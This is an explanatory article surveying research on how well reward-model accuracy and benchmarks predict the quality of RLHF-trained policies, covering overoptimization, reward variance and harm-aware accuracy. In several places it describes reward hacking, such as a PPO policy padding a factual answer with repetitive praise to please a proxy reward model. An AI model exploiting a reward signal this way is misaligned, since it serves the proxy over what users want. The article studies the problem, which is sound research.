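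A developer who chooses between two training runs by a small difference in validation loss can pick the worse reward model, as these five proxies show. Their losses were too close together to show that validation loss is useless for telling a good reward model from a bad one. Coste and colleagues avoided the choice by scoring each response with all five proxies and using the lowest score, so a response had to do well on all of them. This eliminated overoptimization in best-of-N even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. It would not have worked if the proxies all had the same faults, which suggests that the random seed alone determines some of those faults.

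The samples also show what overoptimization looks like. When asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single proxy answered correctly, then added a long paragraph that repeatedly described the airport as a major hub and a popular destination.

### Ten reward models and ninety comparisons

The five proxies differed too little for a general test of held-out metrics. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced larger differences. They combined eight public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, into about 112,000 pairs, and made ten versions of the training data by randomly flipping a different share of the labels in each. They arranged the flips so that, for example, the versions with 5% and 15% of their labels flipped would disagree on 10% of the pairs. They then trained a reward model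 on each version, starting each time from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta.

Each of the ten reward models served in turn as gold, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. A gold reward model could therefore have been trained on partly wrong labels, but the test is still valid because the gold model only has to define a target that the proxies miss by different amounts. The researchers needed only one optimized policy per reward model and method, since the policy optimized against a given reward model serves as the ideal when that model is gold and as an imperfect policy when another model is.

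Wen and colleagues took 2,733 unique prompts from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models that covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, code, mathematics and safety. They measured accuracy as the share of response pairs that the proxy and the gold reward model put in the same order. They drew 1,280 samples per prompt for best-of-N and used PPO for reinforcement learning, again starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct in both cases.

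They measured the outcome with what they call the normalised drop ratio. If $J$ is the mean gold score of a policy's responses, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, and $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ the policies optimized against the proxy and the gold reward model with the same settings, then

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Suppose the starting policy has a mean gold score of 1.0. Optimizing against the gold reward model raises it to 3.0, and optimizing against the proxy raises it to 2.2. The ratio is 1.2/2.0, or 0.6, so the proxy produced 60% of the improvement that the gold reward model did. A higher ratio is better, despite the word "drop" in its name. A ratio of 1 means the two improvements were equal, and a negative ratio means optimizing against the proxy lowered the policy's gold score.

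### Accuracy and the quality of the policy

More accurate proxies tended to produce better policies, and more reliably with best-of-N than with PPO:

| Measure of agreement between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation (compares the two rankings) | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Kendall correlation (compares the models two at a time) | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the policy from the most accurate proxy | 0.633 | 0.517 |

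Without ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.465 means that the more accurate of two proxies led to the better PPO policy about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For best-of-N, the figure is 83%. The last row shows how well a developer would do by always choosing the most accurate proxy. The value would be 1 if that proxy always gave the best policy, 0.5 if it always gave the second best, and 0.31 on average if the developer picked one of the nine at random.

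Wen and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to how far each moves the policy. Best-of-N selects from responses the starting policy generates, so pairs of ordinary responses resemble those the proxy ranks. PPO changes the policy step by step and can produce responses that the starting policy almost never would. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor to the benchmark they used, also predict best-of-N results well.

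The researchers call the correlation of 0.753 weak. That seems too harsh, but the experiment favoured accuracy, because flipping labels at ten different rates guarantees that some reward models are much worse than others. Even so, proxies with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. In a further test, the researchers left the labels unchanged and trained the proxies on increasing amounts of data. With best-of-N, accuracy then predicted the outcome much less well, possibly because the proxies were more alike. Developers choosing among several decent reward models are also comparing models that are much alike.

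### How the choice of test pairs changed the correlation

The correlation also depends on which prompts and responses go into the test. When Wen and colleagues measured both accuracy and outcome within a single category of prompts, they found large differences:

| Category | Spearman, best-of-N | Spearman, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.529 | 0.349 |
| Difficult chat | 0.682 | 0.484 |
| Code | 0.717 | 0.527 |
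| Mathematics | 0.610 | 0.145 |
| Safety | 0.687 | 0.533 |

Under PPO, ranking the proxies by their accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted the policy's mathematics performance hardly better than a random ranking would. Accuracy on safety prompts predicted it better (0.313), and also predicted ordinary chat performance much better than accuracy on chat prompts did (0.611 against 0.349). The researchers suggest that the categories influence one another during PPO because a single policy learns from all the prompts together. In best-of-N, the proxy chooses separately for each prompt, so one category cannot influence another. A developer therefore cannot assume that accuracy on safety prompts alone is the best predictor of whether a reward model will make a policy more harmless.

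The researchers also tested the effect of wording by having GPT-4o paraphrase a growing share of the test prompts while they kept the original prompts for the policy. This hardly affected the correlation for best-of-N, but for PPO the Spearman correlation fell steadily as the share of paraphrased prompts rose. The researchers also instructed GPT-4o to turn safety-related prompts into safe ones, so some rewrites probably changed more than the wording.

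Test responses from the model that the developer is about to optimize did not consistently give the highest correlation. With responses from that model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.644 for best-of-N, lower than with RewardBench's original responses, and 0.648 for PPO, slightly higher. With responses from Vicuna-7B, which was not the model being optimized, the correlation was 0.703 for best-of-N and 0.527 for PPO.

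With five responses per prompt instead of two, the researchers could compare ten pairs per prompt instead of one, and the correlation rose slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. When they held the total number of responses constant, using fewer prompts with more responses each generally worked better. But more responses per prompt also give annotators more pairs to compare, and when the researchers fixed the number of comparisons instead, the advantage largely disappeared for PPO.

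They also tried calibration error, which measures whether a reward model is right as often as its margins imply. It barely correlated with the outcome (0.173 and 0.063). This calibration error is averaged over all the pairs, whereas *Whether or Where?* (2026) looks at calibration among the highest-scoring responses and treats it as a signal of overoptimization in best-of-N.

How well accuracy predicted the outcome depended more on the quality of the responses in a pair than on which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the chosen response came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, the most informative pairs contained one response from near the top and one from the middle. During PPO, the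 policy soon produces responses that are mostly good by the starting policy's standard, so the proxy's ability to recognise bad ones no longer matters much.

### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

In the simplest account of overoptimization, the proxy's score is the gold score plus random noise. If both are normally distributed and independent, and $\rho^2$ is the gold score's share of the variance of the proxy score, the accuracy on random pairs is

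$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

Gao and colleagues prove that $\rho^2$ is also the share of any increase in proxy score that carries over to the gold score. At 75% accuracy, half of the increase carries over, and at 90% accuracy, about 90% does. On this account, developers would need to know only the accuracy, and the gold score would never fall, however strongly they optimized the proxy score.

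Wen and colleagues' best-of-N results differ from this. The gold score hardly fell as the number of samples grew when the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels. When 15% of its training labels were flipped, the gold score fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies with accuracies similar to those in the first case.

Two invented reward models show how this can happen. The first ranks responses perfectly, except that one in a thousand is worthless but gets the highest score. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so accuracy is at least 99.8%. Best-of-16 returns a worthless response for 1.6% of prompts, which a developer might overlook. Best-of-1,280 returns one for 72% of prompts.

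The second reward model ranks the best tenth of responses correctly and above all the others, but it orders the others at random. It is right on all of the 19% of pairs that include a response from the best tenth and on half of the remaining pairs, so its accuracy is 59.5%. With 1,280 samples, at least one is practically certain to come from the best tenth, so the reward model selects the best sample. A developer who compared the two by accuracy would choose the first reward model, even though it fails.

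The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the exponential factor in its ideal policy favours the highest-scoring responses most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse the case in which the starting policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a penalty constant $\beta$ of 0.1, the ideal policy draws 63% of its responses from the starting policy's best-scoring tenth. Its KL divergence is 1.3, less than for best-of-16. In their calculations, a proxy that reversed the order of the best responses looked acceptable at a small KL divergence, but the win rate collapsed as the divergence grew. A proxy that was accurate only for the top 10% of responses came close to the ideal win rate at a moderate divergence.

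Zhang and colleagues then tested the idea by training a policy with rubrics as the reward. A rubric is a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. The policy's win rate against a stronger model was 36.8% when they refined the rubrics by comparing two very good responses to each prompt, and 33.5% when the two responses were merely good. This result agrees with the theory, but the difference is modest, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses.

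Optimization can also lead a policy to produce answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are better throughout the training pairs. The proxy may then learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra text has stopped helping. They expect this kind of failure to account for most of the decline in gold scores. Held-out pairs from the same source as the training pairs cannot reveal it, because none of them contain answers that long.

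### What the simulation leaves out

Wen and colleagues' gold reward models, proxies and starting policy all came from the same language model, so they are likely to have more in common with one another than a reward model has with people. Real training could therefore go wrong in ways that this experiment could not show. Gao and colleagues raise the same concern about their own simulation, and add that it leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. A single gold score also combines helpfulness and harmlessness, so it is impossible to tell from a normalised drop ratio of 0.6 which of them got worse.

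The label errors were also artificial. They were random flips, and a reward model with enough data can average many of those out. Human errors are often systematic. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, favoured responses with dead web addresses, and collecting more labels from the same people would not average out errors of that kind.

The main experiments also used no KL penalty, although developers usually include one. When Wen and colleagues added penalties of different strengths, the Spearman correlation for PPO rose from 0.484 without a penalty to 0.669 with a constant of 0.05, then fell to 0.627 at 0.10. A moderate penalty keeps the policy nearer to its starting point, where accuracy is more informative. But the main experiment gave 0.610 in what appears to be the same no-penalty setting, and with only ten reward models, differences of about 0.1 between correlations may be noise.

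Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied the errors of real reward models instead of artificial label errors. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 public reward models, with another public reward model as gold. The correlation between accuracy and the rise in gold score was below 0.4 in all settings and negative in some. Unlike the reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment, these were not trained on a graded series of labels from clean to badly corrupted, which may be why accuracy was a much weaker predictor.

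Shang and colleagues also explain why some errors do no harm. Training still makes a bad response less probable if its score is too high but below the policy's average. An error can even help, as it did in one of their simulations. The best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8, and all others had −1. The policy was initially more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one. Trained on these true rewards, it concentrated on the mediocre response and stalled there. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, the policy moved directly to the best one, although the altered reward no longer distinguished the mediocre response from the bad ones.

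An adjusted accuracy measure based on this analysis no longer counts a pair as wrong when the rejected response scores below the policy's average. The adjusted measure depends on the policy, so the same reward model can have different values for different policies. It usually predicted the outcome better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the outcome was also below 0.4. Both measures depend only on whether scores are in the right order, so they don't reflect how widely a reward model spreads its scores, which affects how fast a policy learns.

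## A perfectly accurate reward model that trained a policy slowly

A reward model's accuracy is only a weak guide to the quality of the resulting policy, since the correlation between the two is below 0.4. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) goes further, claiming that beyond a certain point, a more accurate reward model produces a worse policy.

The researchers used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models from Google, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers varied how long they trained each reward model, which gave accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then scored the finished policies with another reward model for each quality. They report that the best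 policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy for all three qualities and model sizes. They suspect that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting.

The evidence for a paradox is weak. The reward models used as judges were right in only 70% to 78% of cases, hardly more often than the best reward models being tested. Each result is also the best of many combinations of reward model and training length. Only one reward model in each set can be the most accurate, so chance alone would often rank another one first. But a more accurate reward model can also train a worse policy for a reason unrelated to overfitting.

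### Order and spacing

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out how the spacing of a reward model's scores, which accuracy ignores, affects reinforcement learning. The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number, $\theta_y$, for each possible response, where a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. If $V(x)$ is the average reward of the policy's responses to a prompt, its gradient is

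$$\frac{\partial V(x)}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - V(x)\big)$$

Training raises the number for a response that scores above the average. The push is stronger the further above average the response scores and the more often the policy writes it. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, there is almost no push in any direction. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are:

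$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-V(x))^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The second form is half the average squared difference in score between two responses that the policy generates for the same prompt. For this simple policy, the length of the gradient is at most the square root of the variance.

Suppose that a policy answers a question clearly 40% of the time, correctly but confusingly 59% of the time, and wrongly 1% of the time. Two reward models both put the clear answer first and the wrong one last, so both have an accuracy of 100%. They also use the same range of scores:

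| | Policy's probability | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| Confusing answer | 59% | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong answer | 1% | −1 | −1 |
| Reward variance | | 0.258 | 0.040 |
| Initial push towards the clear answer | | 0.244 | 0.032 |

The first reward model pushes the policy towards the clear answer almost eight times as hard as the second does. The second separates the wrong answer from the other two, but the policy hardly ever writes the wrong answer, so it learns little from that distinction.

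In best-of-N sampling, the two reward models would always select the same response. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. This may be one reason accuracy predicted the best-of-N results better than the PPO results in Wen and colleagues' experiment with flipped labels.

A small gradient at the start would not matter much if it grew quickly during training. Razin and colleagues show that it cannot, because the higher derivatives are also small when the variance is low. For a policy that writes token by token, they prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

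$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(x)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward used in training.

They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly while a very inaccurate one trains it quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others and ranks the rest in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, it would be right on only 0.2% of pairs. It still works if the policy already writes the good response reasonably often. The proof covers only the simple policy with a separate number for each response. In a real language model, all responses share the same parameters, so training on one response also changes the probabilities of others.

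Reward variance might explain part of the T5 results. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the reward models that trained the best policies for relevance and completeness gave more varied scores than the most accurate reward models did. For factuality, however, the reward models that trained the best policies gave less varied scores than the most accurate ones.

### Six reward models for one policy

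Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model that they first fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. They relabeled the UltraFeedback pairs with ArmoRM, a public reward model that served as the gold reward model. They then trained reward models on 80% of the pairs and kept the prompts from the other 20%, about 8,300, for training the policy. The reinforcement learning algorithm was RLOO, which samples several responses to a prompt (two in this experiment) and compares each one's score with those of the others.

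The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs, some from the fine-tuned Pythia model and the rest from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by multiplying the gold scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This kept every pair in the right order but removed nearly all of the difference in score between responses to those prompts.

Multiplying all scores by 10 would multiply the variance by 100, so the researchers rescaled each reward model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 across all prompts and responses. The reward variance is then roughly the share of the total variation that is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts and provides no information about which response the policy should prefer.

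| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia pairs for 100% of prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Pythia pairs for 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Pythia pairs for 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Pythia pairs for 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Pythia pairs for none | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores, compressed on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
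| Gold reward model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, one of those raised it faster than the gold reward model did.

The researchers measured how well each property predicted the gain in gold score after one epoch, which in their setup covered half of the prompts. They also tried a combined measure, the average of the variance and the accuracy on both kinds of pairs. Alongside the main experiment, they ran several with the smaller Pythia-1B:

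| Setting | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | −0.507 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | −0.070 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | −0.507 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward model | 0.391 | 0.264 | −0.176 | 0.732 |

Variance had by far its highest correlation in the main experiment, but even that figure comes from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to demonstrate their point. If the six models were independent cases, the 95% interval around 0.834 would run from about 0.07 to 0.98, and the interval around −0.507 from about −0.93 to 0.52. The combined measure did well in three of the four settings. In the other, the five trained reward models had similar variances, so variance could not distinguish between them.

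The five trained reward models also cannot show whether variance or on-policy accuracy matters more, because ranking them by either one gave the same order in the main experiment. Only the compressed reward model separates the two properties, and developers are unlikely to encounter one like it. They could also detect its fault with held-out pairs, because on the affected prompts the margins would be close to zero and the validation loss close to 0.693.

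The reinforcement learning algorithm also matters. GRPO, a widely used relative of RLOO, normally divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would undo most of the compression. Razin and colleagues used GRPO only in a separate experiment with public reward models. In preliminary tests, they tried multiplying all rewards by a constant, but the pattern did not change because this increases the gradient and the noise in its estimates equally. They suggest training reward models to give larger margins instead.

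Accuracy matters more as training continues. In longer runs against the less accurate reward models, the gold score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, which is overoptimization. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold score at a lower KL divergence, so they changed less for the same improvement. High variance therefore helps mainly in short runs, but developers usually keep these runs short.

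### When off-policy accuracy misleads

A developer choosing among the five trained reward models by accuracy on UltraFeedback responses would have picked the one trained without any Pythia pairs, which had the lowest variance and the lowest accuracy on Pythia's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimization. They conclude that off-policy accuracy can mislead when the test responses differ greatly from the policy's.

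Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from test responses written by the model they were about to optimize. They trained all their reward models on the same responses and changed only the share of wrong labels. A reward model trained with more wrong labels is likely to be worse at ranking responses from any source, so the reward models came out in much the same order whichever test responses were used. Razin and colleagues instead changed whose responses the reward models learned from, so the reward models that did better on one source's responses often did worse on the other's.

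The strength of the policy may also have contributed. Pythia-2.8B is much weaker than many of the models that wrote the UltraFeedback responses, so its answers probably looked quite unlike theirs. Developers who compare public reward models are closer to the situation Razin and colleagues studied, because those reward models differ in their training responses as well as their label quality. Testing the reward models on samples from the policy is worthwhile for these developers.

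### The same reward model with different starting policies

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. In the example with three answers, suppose a different policy gives the confusing answer 1% of the time and the wrong answer 59% of the time. The first reward model's variance is now 0.95 and the second's is 0.97. The second reward model trained the original policy slowly, but it is as useful as the first for this one. This policy rarely gives the confusing answer, so the variance depends mostly on how well the reward model separates wrong answers from clear ones.

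Razin and colleagues looked for the same effect with four public reward models and six starting policies. The gain in gold score depended on both the reward model and the policy:

| | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off-policy accuracy** | 83.8% | 80.2% | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| **Gain in gold score:** | | | | |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
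| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B had the highest off-policy accuracy but was the best choice for only one policy, Llama-3.2-1B. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was best for four, although its lead for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was smaller than the variation between runs. When the researchers used GRPO instead of RLOO for Llama-3.2-1B, all four reward models gave similar gains. The best reward model can therefore depend on the algorithm as well as the policy.

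The results for RM-Gemma-2B show that variance alone is no better as a criterion. This reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and every policy's training reward rose more with it than with any other reward model. But it ranked only 64% to 68% of the policies' own responses correctly, and it produced the smallest gain in gold score for four of the six policies.

The two Instruct models, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, had lower reward variance than the other four policies with every reward model. When a policy's responses to a prompt are all much alike, even a good reward model gives them similar rewards.

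### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

A reward model can also slow down learning by scoring the wrong responses generously. Shang and colleagues, whose simulation showed that a wrong reward can sometimes help, sort errors by their effect on the policy:

| Effect | Error | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad response gets a higher score than the best one | Training can lead the policy to the bad response |
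| Harmful | A bad response that the policy often writes gets a middling score | The policy can stall on it before it finds the best response |
| Benign | A bad response gets too high a score, but one below the policy's average | Training generally still makes it less probable |
| Benign | The error concerns a response that the policy hardly ever writes | It has almost no influence on training |
| Beneficial | A mediocre response gets a low score | The policy no longer stalls on it |

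The beneficial case arises only if the policy initially writes the mediocre response more often than the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can then be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. Their proof assumes that training on one response does not affect the others. If the two responses are similar, learning the mediocre one can help the policy reach the best one.

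They found a similar effect with rewards from a task check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When each constraint earned half the reward and one was much easier than the other, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one. When it received a reward only for meeting both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Removing partial credit kept the policy from learning only the easier constraint, but it then had to produce a fully correct response by chance before it received any reward.

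### Harm-aware accuracy

The adjusted measure that Shang and colleagues based on these categories is called harm-aware accuracy. For pairs, it is

$$\mathrm{HAcc} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{r(x,y_l) < \max\big(r(x,y_w),\, \bar V(x)\big)\big\}\Big]$$

Here $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of ten responses that the policy generates for the prompt. If a reward model gives the chosen response 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5, ordinary accuracy counts the pair as wrong. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct if $\bar V(x)$ is 0.8, because training would push the policy away from both responses, but as wrong if $\bar V(x)$ is 0.3.

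This makes harm-aware accuracy at least as high as ordinary accuracy, but less informative when the policy writes better responses than those in the test pairs. Most rejected responses then score below the policy's average, so even a poor reward model gets high harm-aware accuracy.

Shang and colleagues found that harm-aware accuracy was usually a better predictor than ordinary accuracy, though still a weak one. The pattern was similar when they replaced the gold score with win rates from a GPT judge. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

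For three of the policies, the following table compares the largest gain in gold score from any of the 13 reward models with the gain from the one that each measure ranked first:

| Starting policy | Largest gain | Highest ordinary accuracy | Highest harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.374 | 0.278 | 0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.457 | 0.376 | 0.457 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.281 | 0.236 | 0.218 |

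Harm-aware accuracy picked the best reward model for both Llama policies but one of the worst for OLMo. The two successes are less impressive than they look because they depended on very few pairs. For all three policies, ordinary accuracy ranked Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B first, while harm-aware accuracy ranked it second, just behind GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers measured both kinds of accuracy on 500 pairs, and the two reward models' harm-aware scores differed by two pairs for the larger Llama policy, four for the smaller one and one for OLMo. A different sample could easily have reversed the choice. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was also the best of the four reward models for both Llama policies in Razin and colleagues' experiment, so its advantage there is probably real even though the difference in harm-aware accuracy was small.

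Neither accuracy measure predicted the worst result. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward had an ordinary accuracy of 82.8%, the sixth highest of the 13, and gave OLMo its largest gain. When used to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it lowered the gold score by 1.945, far more than any other reward model raised it. Its harm-aware accuracy for that policy was 85.0%, the same as that of a reward model that raised the gold score by 0.389. A developer would have found the problem only by training the policy and examining its responses.

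The choice of prompts also affected how well the measures predicted the gain. Shang and colleagues normally measured accuracy on the prompts they used to train the policy. When they used RewardBench 2 instead, both measures' correlations with the gain turned negative, although the same gold reward model had labelled the responses. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2, at 39%, but gave OLMo and the larger Llama policy their second-largest gains. The most accurate reward model, at 74%, gave OLMo its smallest gain.

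## Reward-model benchmarks compared with the results of training

Developers who don't want to build their own test pairs can look up a reward model's score on a public benchmark, which is a shared held-out preference set. Running *RewardBench 2* on a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes, far less than training a policy with each candidate and comparing the results. The benchmark can replace that work only if it ranks reward models in roughly the same order as the policies trained with them. Shang and colleagues found negative correlations on this benchmark, which is a reason to check whether the rankings match.

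### How RewardBench and its successor score a reward model

RewardBench (2024) was the first benchmark of this kind. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes it as having 2,985 prompts with two responses each, in four groups: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the pairs come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, with hand-checked labels. Others pair correct code with buggy code. The safety prompts include requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer. The score is accuracy, so random guessing gives 50%.

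Good reward models now score so high on RewardBench that their scores differ little. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia built four reward models on Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and all four scored between 92% and 95%.

*RewardBench 2* is harder and has 1,865 prompts. Outside the Ties group, a reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished messages from real chatbot users. Earlier benchmarks often reused prompts from tests of finished policies, which could make the benchmarks appear to predict results on those tests better than they do.

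| Group | Prompts | Correct response | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Is accurate | Contain factual errors |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Meets a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Break the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the right answer | Reach wrong answers |
| Safety | 450 | Declines the request | Comply with it |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
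| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers | Wrong answers |

The Ties prompts include "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on them if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Only this group tests the spacing of the scores as well as their order. The final score is the unweighted average of the six group scores, so one precise-instructions prompt counts about three times as much as one Focus prompt.

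Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The format alone could account for much of the drop, because on most prompts a model must rank the correct response above three incorrect ones instead of one. If a reward model had a 90% chance of ranking the correct response above each incorrect one, and the three comparisons were independent, it would get 73% of these prompts right.

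The source of the errors also affects the score. For the factuality group, the researchers collected natural mistakes and also instructed models to insert subtle ones. Reward models caught the inserted mistakes more easily, so tests built only from those can exaggerate how well a reward model will catch a policy's natural mistakes.

Every item in the safety group combines one response that declines with three that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would get a perfect score. Scores on this group therefore can't show whether a reward model will train a policy to refuse harmless requests. The older RewardBench tests for this by including requests that the model should answer.

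### Twelve metrics tested against human votes

Frick and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to know which measurements of a reward model predict how much people will like the resulting policy. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' responses and vote for one. The second contains 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction-following, each with 32 responses from one model and a task check that marks every response right or wrong. The researchers calculated 12 metrics:

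| Part | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | Accuracy | Agreement with the voter on each pair, leaving out ties |
| Human votes | Spearman and Kendall correlations | Agreement with voters on the ranking of the 20 models that wrote the responses |
| Human votes | Row-wise Pearson correlation | Agreement on the models' win rates against one another |
| Human votes | Separability | How many models the reward model can tell apart with confidence |
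| Human votes | Confidence agreement | Whether its confident rankings match the voters' |
| Human votes | Brier score | Overconfidence in its rankings |
| Task checks | Accuracy | How often it prefers a right response to a wrong one |
| Task checks | Area under the ROC curve | How well its scores separate right responses from wrong ones |
| Task checks | Maximum score | The best result of best-of-N for any N up to 32 |
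| Task checks | End score | The result of best-of-N at N = 32 |
| Task checks | Error | The squared gap between the selected response and the best one available |

The researchers then trained nine policies, each with a different public reward model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored these responses, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen response. The researchers drew the rejected response's rank at random, using the same draw for all nine reward models. They trained Llama on each set of pairs with DPO and put the policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing.

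| Reward model | Accuracy, human votes | Spearman, human votes | Accuracy, task checks | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 61% | 1189 |
| *Llama before DPO* | | | | *1178* |
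| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 61% | 1172 |

Arena scores work like Elo ratings, so the best policy would win about 56% of comparisons with the worst. Each score has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below the model they started from, but the differences are within the margin of error. The largest reward model by far, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

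Accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena scores best, while the Spearman and Kendall correlations hardly predicted them. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models almost exactly as voters did but had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs. Ranking models involves averaging over thousands of pairs, which cancels many mistakes, but in DPO each mistake puts a wrong label on a pair that the policy learns from.

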